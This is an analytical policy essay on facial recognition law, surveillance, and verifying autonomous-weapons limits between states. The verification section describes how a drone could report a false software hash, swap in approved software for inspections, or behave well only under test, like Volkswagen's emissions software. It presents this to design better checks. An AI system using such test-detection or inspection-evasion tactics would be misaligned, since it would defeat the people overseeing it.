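The software hasn't changed during the week, so an inspector would have to read the recorded purpose of each search, but the Act gives her no power to ask about Tuesday's. The intelligence service must still obey its country's constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, but neither sets a test standard or a rule for confirming matches. The port could limit the problem by requiring a separate list, log and approval for each purpose, and a new approval before anyone moves a name between lists.

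### The Council of Europe, the United States and Britain

The Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention requires parties to keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, offer remedies and assess whether some uses need a ban, but it does not ban any use itself. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to national security, though they must still respect human rights law there.

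The United States has no federal statute specifically for police facial recognition, and state and city police follow local rules. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires civilian federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, assess its effects, monitor it and offer people an appeal. It presumes that identifying strangers by their faces in public is high-impact, but an agency's own chief AI officer can waive the requirements. The 2025 memorandum excludes national security systems. Trump's June 2026 memorandum forbids "unlawful surveillance" with those systems but leaves the definition to other laws.

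British police rely on general laws about human rights, equality and data protection, together with national guidance and each force's own policy. On 4 November, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, called this a "vast patchwork" in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). It promised a specific law, independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could seek an injunction against a force that breaks the rules.

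| | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention | US federal rules | Britain now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police | Banned, with three exceptions | No specific rule | Allowed; federal civilian agencies must test and oversee it | Allowed under general law and police policy |
| Who approves a use | A judge or independent authority | Each party decides | The agency | A senior police officer |
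| National security | Excluded | Parties may exclude it | Separate presidential memorandum | Separate surveillance laws |

The British plan is still mostly an outline. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports it, but in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice offer little accountability when police break them. Parliament had not yet received the bill when Webster wrote on 17 November.

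The Home Office wants to use live facial recognition for "general immigration enforcement". According to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* (2026), watchlists could include people who have overstayed a visa, which the article treats as a civil matter. The Home Office named Webster as one of the outside overseers, but he told reporters that nobody had consulted him and that immigration was outside his remit.

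Early border results are modest. IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reports that trials at Holyhead, a Welsh ferry port, recorded 10,264 faces and two positive alerts. These figures don't measure whether the cameras deter people from trying to cross, which they might.

### Finding named suspects in a crowd

London's Metropolitan Police has a published policy on live facial recognition. In April 2026, Holgate and Farbey (2026), the High Court judges in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, held that its rules are clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions by individual officers. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the court did not decide whether the police should scan so many people to find so few. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition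 policy*, also finds that the narrow challenge left significant questions open. The claimants were expected to appeal, according to Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*.

**Who may be on the list.** The London police may use the cameras at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and infrastructure, or when they have specific intelligence about where someone will be. The purpose determines who can be on the list. At a crime hotspot, it can include anyone wanted by the courts and people suspected of the kinds of crime common there, which may be theft or drug offences as well as terrorism.

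That last category has no minimum level of seriousness. In TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, gave an unpaid parking fine as a case where police should not use facial recognition. For that limit to hold, the new law will have to set a minimum.

It will also have to specify how likely a wanted person must be to turn up before police can use the cameras. The Home Office would allow them only where officers believe wanted people "could be present", which is true of most busy streets. Twelve rights groups want police to show that the particular person will be there, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). Police can rarely be certain of that, so a workable rule would probably require a recent sighting or a known habit of going there.

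A clear rule can still permit a great deal. A mathematician working for the claimants estimated that hotspots and the routes into them covered 85% of London. The judges refused to admit his report because it did not help them decide whether the policy was lawful. The police replied that they could not physically put cameras in so much of the city.

**The match threshold.** The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and raises an alert above a set threshold. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the London system at a threshold of 0.6. It falsely matched one passer-by in 6,000 with 10,000 people on the list, and one in 60,000 with 1,000 on the list. At the terminal, using the shorter list would reduce false alerts from about three a day to about one every three days, as much as making the software ten times more accurate would.

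The police raised the threshold to 0.62 and then 0.64 in July 2024. From January to early September that year, they had one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of alerts were false. In the rest of the year, none of the 453 alerts was false, and in roughly the first nine months of 2025 there were 12 false alerts. These are good results, but they don't measure how many wanted people the system missed because of the higher threshold.

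The number of faces scanned is much larger than the number of errors. In eight months, 130 operations scanned about 1.7 million faces, or 13,000 each, against lists averaging 15,537 names. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that police in Hampshire, in southern England, scanned 406,001 faces over a year and made 26 arrests, or one for every 15,600 faces. Whether the scanning is worthwhile depends on whom the police arrested and whether officers could have found them another way.

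The Home Office cites 173 arrests and a 10.5% fall in crime during a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. The fall is relative to the previous year, with no comparison to similar areas, so the cameras may not have caused it.

The London police's facial recognition system immediately deletes the measurements of faces that match nobody on the watchlist. National guidance lets forces keep alerts for up to 31 days, or longer if they are needed as evidence, and tells them to delete the watchlist within a day of the operation. The terminal should also check the photographs that go into its watchlist. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that Merseyside Police, in Liverpool, held off using facial recognition because about 300,000 of its custody photographs were overdue for deletion.

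Before an arrest, an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. The London policy says officers should not treat an alert alone as sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention, and should make further enquiries. But under the policy they are still expected to approach most people who set off an alert.

The experience of Shaun Thompson, one of the claimants, shows why the next step matters. In February 2024, before the current policy, the cameras matched him with his brother, who was wanted for breach of bail. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. They let him go after checking police records about his brother, and a passport photograph on his phone confirmed who he was. Because he resembles his brother, the same software could flag him every time he walked past until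 his brother was taken off the list.

The terminal's rule could require evidence that doesn't depend on the face, and specify that refusing to give fingerprints doesn't count. It should also let officers record, with a person's consent, that he is not the suspect, so that they don't stop him again the next day.

London officers are now also testing facial recognition on their phones. LBC's *Facial recognition tech now on police phones* says the system compares a person with about a million custody photographs. If false matches grew in proportion to the list, as they did in the 2023 test, the rate would rise from one in 6,000 to about one in 60. A close photograph and different software may give much better results, but the police should publish a test with a list that large, because the results for the cameras don't cover it.

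### Errors by demographic group

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. At a threshold of 0.6, the 2023 test found no statistically significant difference by sex or ethnicity. At 0.58 and 0.56, there were more false matches, and they disproportionately affected Black people, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Computer Weekly reported the 0.6 result as "equitable", which is true only at that threshold.

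A finding of no significant difference can also mean that the test was too small. At a rate of one false match per 6,000 faces, a test with 12,000 faces from each of two groups would produce an average of two false matches per group. If one group's true rate were double, that group would average four, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The results of a test meant to rule out bias should therefore include the largest difference the test could have missed.

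The NPL found much bigger differences in a separate system that searches recorded images. Police give it a picture of an unknown suspect, and it looks for similar faces among more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. DIGIT reports false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. At those rates, if police ran 10,000 searches for people from each group who were not in the database, about four searches for white people and 550 for Black people would return a wrong suggestion. The rates were measured at a lower threshold, according to the AI Incident Database, so they don't describe every search.

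UK police chiefs knew that a higher match threshold reduced bias in facial recognition searches. They raised it, then reversed the decision after forces complained of losing leads. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. That is a real loss for detectives, although some of the lost matches were certainly wrong. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many innocent people to risk questioning for each useful lead, so police should not make that decision alone.

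Having an officer check each suggestion, the usual defence of a low threshold, is a weak check because the officer compares the same two faces as the software, which selects people who look like the suspect. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, and held him for nearly ten hours after a facial recognition search wrongly linked him to a burglary. Officers had compared the pictures themselves before the arrest.

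Outside oversight did not find the problem in time either. The ICO, the data regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office says it has bought a replacement without significant bias, which forces can begin using in 2027.

### Why "mass surveillance" is hard to prohibit

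Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, but the term has no agreed definition. It could mean watching many people without suspecting any of them in particular, which would cover the terminal's cameras but also speed cameras and airport scanners. If it means keeping records on many people, it leaves out the London system, which deletes unmatched faces at once. Yet deletion doesn't prevent every harm. Silkie Carlo, the other claimant, stayed away from a demonstration at the King's coronation because police had announced that they would use the cameras there.

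Combining records is a harder problem. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court required police to get a warrant before obtaining a week of a suspect's phone location records from his phone company. But federal agencies have bought similar records from data brokers without a warrant, arguing that anyone can buy them. In 2022, an expert panel told the US director of national intelligence that commercial data now covers nearly everyone, in detail that once required targeting a particular person. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to require a warrant for such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it.

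People can be identified in these records without their names. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) examined the phone locations of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them.

Suppose the harbour police buy phone locations, read number plates at the gate, obtain ferry bookings and keep a list of people who attended a public meeting. Each step may be lawful, but together the records can show which islanders went to the meeting, who travelled with them, and which of them visited a clinic afterwards. No official had to justify collecting that information, because none of them decided to collect it.

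The law left this gap partly because joining records used to take so much labor. If an analyst needs four hours to assemble one person's records, doing so for a million people takes about 2,200 working years. If a language model can do it for ten cents a person, the same work costs $100,000. These figures are invented, but they show how a practical limit can disappear without any change in the law.

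A ban on "mass surveillance" leaves too much to interpretation. A government could instead require agencies to get the same approval to buy data as to demand it, and a separate approval to combine two collections of data. It could also forbid searches that start from a lawful activity, such as attending a meeting, rather than from a suspected crime. An auditor could use the logs to check compliance with each rule.

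### The case for flexibility

Security services object that they often don't know whom they are looking for. A rule that requires a named suspect doesn't help them find an unknown bomber, and he can learn what to avoid from a published list of methods. They also say that approval can come too late to stop a threat.

British intelligence services objected more narrowly to the rules on bulk personal datasets, collections in which most of the people are of no interest to them. Since 2016 they have needed a warrant, approved by a judicial commissioner, to keep and examine each dataset. They argued that this was excessive for material anyone could download, and that it slowed the training of machine-learning tools. In 2024 Parliament created a lighter procedure for data about which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Once a commissioner approves a category of such data, a service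 can add datasets to it.

The faster procedure is reasonable for a telephone directory, but the privacy test is applied to each dataset separately, and the harm may come from combining several. The services could keep the faster procedure and still need separate approval to combine datasets.

The other objections also justify flexibility on some matters but not all. A service can keep its targets secret while publishing the rules for choosing them, and a judge with a security clearance can examine both. In emergencies, the EU's 24-hour rule lets police act first and ask for permission afterwards. Searching for an unknown attacker may justify examining many people's records for a short time, but it doesn't justify keeping them all or using them later against petty thieves.

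The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, makes a related argument for the police, saying she wants a framework flexible enough to keep up with the technology, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* (2026). A law can do this by fixing the permitted purposes and approval rules while letting Parliament add new devices, which Webster also supports. Lord Foster, who chairs the Lords committee that questioned Mahmood, asked why she had allowed police to move from vans to fixed cameras before the law was ready. She answered that a legal basis already existed.

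By then the government had promised more than £26 million for a national facial recognition system and £11.6 million for live facial recognition in a January white paper, according to Biometric Update's *Live facial recognition procurement under scrutiny in UK policing inquiry*. A committee of MPs is asking what safeguards police technology needs and will take evidence until 3 February 2027.

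## Agreeing and verifying limits between states

A government can order its own police and armed forces to obey a limit, but not a rival's. If the port's government restrains its drones and the state across the bay only pretends to, the port may lose ships because it kept its word. Both sides may prefer that neither has a certain weapon, and still build it for fear that the other will.

### When restraint pays

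Suppose the two states agree on a limit, and mutual restraint is worth 3 to each of them on an invented scale. A state that cheats undetected gets 4. A state that the other side catches gets 1, because the other side then abandons the limit too. If p is the chance of detection, cheating is worth on average

4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p

This is less than 3 when p is above one third, so inspectors can miss most of the cheating and still make it a bad bet. In general, restraint pays when

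p > (C − R) / (C − D)

where C is the value of undetected cheating, R of mutual restraint and D of detected cheating. If the forbidden weapon could win a war and C is therefore 10, the chance of detection has to exceed 78%. If cheating gains a state nothing, the limit needs no inspectors at all.

Inspectors may also wrongly accuse a state that is complying. If this happens one time in ten and the accused state's payoff is 1, the average payoff from restraint falls to 2.8, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 33% to 40%.

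Detection deters cheating only if someone responds to it. If the victim cannot counter the weapon and its allies do nothing, the cheating state keeps most of its gain. In this example, once D reaches 3, even certain detection does not deter cheating.

Inspections also expose military secrets. This happens whether a state cheats or complies, so it doesn't change the one-third threshold, but it does affect whether a state joins. If having no agreement is worth 2 to a state, joining gains it 1, and it will stay out if it thinks the loss of its secrets would outweigh that gain.

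### Why software is hard to inspect

Older arms control agreements mostly limited things inspectors could count. Under the New START treaty, for instance, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on missiles.

The port's government and its rival might agree that their attack drones will strike only targets that an operator has selected. As with the remote-controlled sentry guns, a state can use the same hardware to follow this rule or break it, and a software update isn't visible from the outside. A drone probably needs some of the forbidden software to follow a selected target after jamming cuts the radio link. An honest state will therefore find it almost as hard to prove compliance as an inspector will to prove a violation.

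The chair of the Geneva experts recorded an understanding in September 2026 that partly avoids this problem. According to the UN transcript, the experts' description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The experts considered wording based on purpose or main function but did not adopt it. Under this description, a drone with the software installed but switched off would probably count as autonomous, so an inspector wouldn't have to know which setting the crew uses in battle. The inspector would still have to find the software, and a crew could install it after the inspection.

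### Ways of checking

Inspectors who open a drone can find out what sensors and warhead it carries and whether it has a link that would let an operator select a target. They can also compute a hash of its software, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, and compare it with the hash of a version both states have approved. A match is evidence that the approved software was on the drone on the day of the inspection. But it doesn't show how the software behaves in unfamiliar conditions, and a rigged drone can report the hash of a file it isn't running.

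Frequent inspections help if they are a surprise. If a state runs forbidden software on 30 days of the year, five unannounced visits on random days have a 35% chance of catching it at least once, just above the threshold. That chance falls to nearly zero if crews can reload the approved version while the inspectors wait at the gate. The inspectors would also learn the sensors' range and frequencies, which would help an enemy jam them.

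**Keeping tamper-evident logs.** Here the state keeps its own records and gives away very little until someone disputes a strike:

1. The drone records each engagement, including the time, the sensor data and the operator's selection of the target.
2. A computer makes a hash of the record together with the previous hash, so that nobody can change or remove an entry without altering all the later ones.
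3. Each day the state sends the hashes, without the records, to a treaty body.
4. If somebody disputes a strike, the state hands over that one record, and the treaty body checks it against the hash.

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the state deposited the hash. It can't prove that the record was true when the drone made it, or that every drone keeps one. If one logged engagement in 100 broke the rule, the treaty body would have to read 41 random records to have a better than one-in-three chance of finding a violation. A government planning to cheat would more likely use drones with no log. The hashes alone reveal how often a force is fighting, unless it adds dummy entries, and each opened record shows what the drone's sensors could see.

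**Supervised demonstrations.** A state could invite its rival to a range and show that its drone holds fire until an operator selects a target. This would prove that the drone can obey the rule, but it might still be able to break it, and the crew could load different software for the demonstration. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Observers would also learn how fast the drone reacts and how far it flies. Demonstrations are more useful for preventing misunderstandings. For example, a state could show its rival what the drone does when it loses its communications link, so that the rival doesn't mistake a fail-safe manoeuvre for an attack.

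**Tracking computing power.** Training the largest general-purpose models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a city uses. A treaty body could follow chip sales and look for the power lines and cooling plants. This could show that a state has the means to train such a model, but not whether the model will be used to plan attacks or write shift reports. Tracking would expose the size and location of data centres, and perhaps their commercial customers. It hardly helps with drones, because engineers can train a classifier like the port's on a few ordinary machines. It also would not detect a force that copied a model someone else had trained.

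**Investigating an incident.** After a strike, investigators can use wreckage, radar tracks and satellite pictures to establish what hit whom, and when. They usually need the attacker's log or the drone's memory to learn whether a person selected the target. An investigation exposes fewer secrets than permanent inspection because it concerns one event, and the enemy may already have the wreckage. But it begins after people have died, and the attacker can refuse to cooperate. An attack far out at sea may leave no evidence.

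Several weak methods can together pass the threshold. If three methods each have a 15% chance of catching a cheat and are independent, they have a 39% chance combined. They may not be independent, since drones hidden in an undeclared depot would escape the inspectors, the logs and the demonstrations.

States have also begun to rule out some verification methods. According to the same UN transcript, Türkiye stated for the record in Geneva that nothing in the experts' text should require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Logs and incident investigations could still work under that condition, but a full examination of a weapon's software could not.

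### The experts' text

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal.

On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the treaty's group of experts adopted a report with elements for a possible instrument. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. An instrument based on it would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, with rules on human judgment and control, risk reduction, and accountability.

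Delegates described the prohibitions very differently the following week, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. France listed clear prohibitions among the report's strengths. Brazil said the experts had diluted them, and the ICRC regretted that the report no longer included a widely supported ban on unpredictable weapons. The ICRC said the report mostly restated existing general principles and rules, and Türkiye had joined the consensus on that understanding. The text therefore seems to forbid little that the law of war didn't already forbid.

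Some of the cuts matter for verification. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that a person authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and targets, and Ireland regretted the loss of legal reviews after a modification. Both provisions dealt with updates, the hardest part of the problem. The United States said the group had needed more time to settle when and how states should review modified systems. Austria blamed a few delegations for proposing fundamental changes at the last minute. Both accounts can be true, because the group would have had no time to answer objections raised that late.

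### Who wanted what

The experts left the next step to the treaty's review conference, which meets every five years and was due in November. The ICRC (2026) had asked the conference to open negotiations on a binding instrument in 2027. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

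The table gives the positions that the governments and the ICRC took at the September meeting and in press reports.

| | On new binding rules | On the next step |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed; existing law suffices | Several more years of expert work, with technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice |
| Russia | Opposed; sees no convincing case for new limits and expects such weapons to reduce harm | A new mandate for discussion, in this forum only |
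| Israel | Opposed the plan for binding negotiations | Continued discussion, without prejudging the result |
| China | Supports developing rules under the convention, without committing itself to binding ones | A mandate acceptable to everyone |
| Treaty supporters, such as Brazil and Austria | In favour | Negotiations on a protocol, using the experts' text |
| ICRC | In favour; would also ban weapons that target people | Immediate negotiations |

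The American and Russian claim that existing law is enough comes from a Reuters interview with the experts' chair, carried by ThePrint in March. It is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks no law governs autonomous weapons, but a weaker one to the ICRC, which wants operational guidance for the people who build and use them. A duty to take feasible precautions doesn't specify how large an area the port's interceptor may defend alone.

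China's position is harder to classify. In a 2018 paper it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them as weapons that nobody can stop once they start and that can evolve beyond human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so China would give up little by accepting the ban. The ban might also not cover the port's interceptor, because the officer has a stop button.

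Others were wary of binding rules for different reasons. India feared that such rules would stigmatise a new technology and hold back legitimate research. Singapore shared the hope for binding rules but argued that a premature treaty without states with significant capabilities would not be very effective. Switzerland and Norway were open to combining binding rules with other guidance, which might let a reluctant state accept part of the package.

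Support for negotiations was broad. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the experts' text, including 66 of the convention's members, just over half of them. During the conference, it counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty, according to Anews. The two counts measure slightly different things, and states that favour a treaty may still disagree about what it should ban.

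### The decision of 21 November 2026

Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that members open negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, AP reports. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency relaying Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, written before the final deal, adds that Washington wanted to spread any negotiations over five years. That would fit the American request for a long mandate, but the conference documents from September don't give a figure.

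Delegates spent much of the week on procedure. Russia objected on the first day to the presence of observers, especially the European Union, before the members had approved an agenda. The talks ran past midnight on the last evening. *Países abrem caminho para acordo global sobre a regulamentação de armas autônomas*, a report by the Brazilian broadcaster Jovem Pan, describes delegates gathered around the Russian representative during a break meant to be short, and 15 of them later conferring in a stairwell. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had refused the word "negotiate" but accepted "elaborate".

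Early on Saturday 21 November, the members agreed that the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the experts will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. It is some progress, because it covers the instrument itself, while the previous mandate covered only the elements of one. But decisions still require consensus, so any state that opposed binding rules in 2026 can block them in 2028. By the time the experts make their recommendation, the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command should be operating, and several armies may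 depend on weapons that the instrument was supposed to limit before they came into use.

### Votes in the General Assembly

No single state can block a resolution in the UN General Assembly, where every state has a vote. On 2 December 2024, the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Officials from 96 countries attended the resulting meeting in New York in May 2025. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to Anews.

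These votes put governments on record but don't bind them. They also understate opposition. The United States was not among the three opponents in 2024, yet two years later it resisted the negotiations that most countries wanted. A state risks little by supporting a resolution when it knows it can still stop a treaty in Geneva.

### Voluntary agreements

Voluntary commitments are less demanding. In 2023 the United States issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states later endorsed it, but China and Russia did not. The endorsing states undertook to conduct legal reviews of weapons, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train staff against automation bias, test systems rigorously, and keep the ability to switch them off. The declaration includes most of the measures the port has had to take for itself,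 but each state judges its own compliance and there are no inspections.

A series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in the same year, where about 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action. A similar number backed a blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles, according to Reuters. Canada, France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine signed, while the United States and China did not. The declaration had no legal force, so the decline in support shows that the main producers may not make even voluntary commitments.

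The United States and China have made more progress in private. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the two governments agreed in September 2026 to a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios and Reuters reported. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". As reported, the agreement does not limit any weapons. It would help by lowering the chance of a false accusation. If one side's drone strays across the bay because of a software fault, a quick and credible explanation may keep the other side from treating it as an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement on naval encounters in 1972, and both continued to build warships.

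The United States has proposed that states exchange information about how they apply the law to autonomous weapons. An honest government could learn from this exchange that a rival's officers face similar problems, and the exchange might lead to a common format for engagement logs. It would not reveal whether a government was lying.

### A treaty with or without the main producers

If consensus fails again, supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as others did for the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as a possible forum. Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reports that, after an earlier failure in Geneva, diplomats objected that a ban among countries that don't make the weapons would be of little use. South Africa supports negotiations but warned in September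 2026 against moving them out of the convention, because separate forums could deepen divisions.

Suppose, for illustration, that the main producers' forces cause 90% of false engagements by autonomous weapons and everyone else causes 10%. A strict treaty without the producers prevents 80% of its members' false engagements, or 8% of the total. A weak treaty that includes everyone prevents 10% of the total. If both treaties were certain to be adopted, the weak one would be slightly better. But if the strict one is certain and the weak one has less than an 80% chance, the strict one prevents more on average. If the strict treaty also led the producers to avoid 5% of their own false engagements, it would prevent 12.5% of the total.

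Some evidence supports this last effect. The United States never joined the mine treaty, but it used almost no anti-personnel mines for about three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. Autonomous weapons may be harder to stigmatise than mines, because a mine's fragments identify it as a mine, whereas a drone that chose its own target leaves the same wreckage as one that a pilot steered.

The mine treaty also shows how restraint can break down when a rival does not share it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew in 2025 and 2026 because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. In the earlier formula, the threat raised the value of having mines above the value of restraint. After one bad raid, the port's government might leave a treaty on autonomous weapons for the same reason.

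Including the producers also has a drawback. The 1995 laser protocol was negotiated in this same consensus forum, but it required the main producers to give up little. A treaty that the United States and Russia both accept will probably restrict what they don't plan to do anyway. It could still be worth having if it required engagement logs or help with investigating incidents, since those would make later limits easier to verify.

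The supporters don't have to choose yet, because they can work on the experts' instrument until 2028 while preparing a stricter text. The stricter text would give the reluctant states a reason to compromise. If the supporters announce too early that they will leave, they remove that reason. If they have no text ready in 2028, extending the talks again will be the easiest outcome.

States can also agree now on limits that nobody gains by breaking. Two rival states on either side of a bay could tell civil pilots where their autonomous interceptors operate, and make each interceptor disarm itself if it leaves that area. A state that broke the disarming rule would mostly endanger its own ferries and aircraft, so its rival would have little need to inspect the software.
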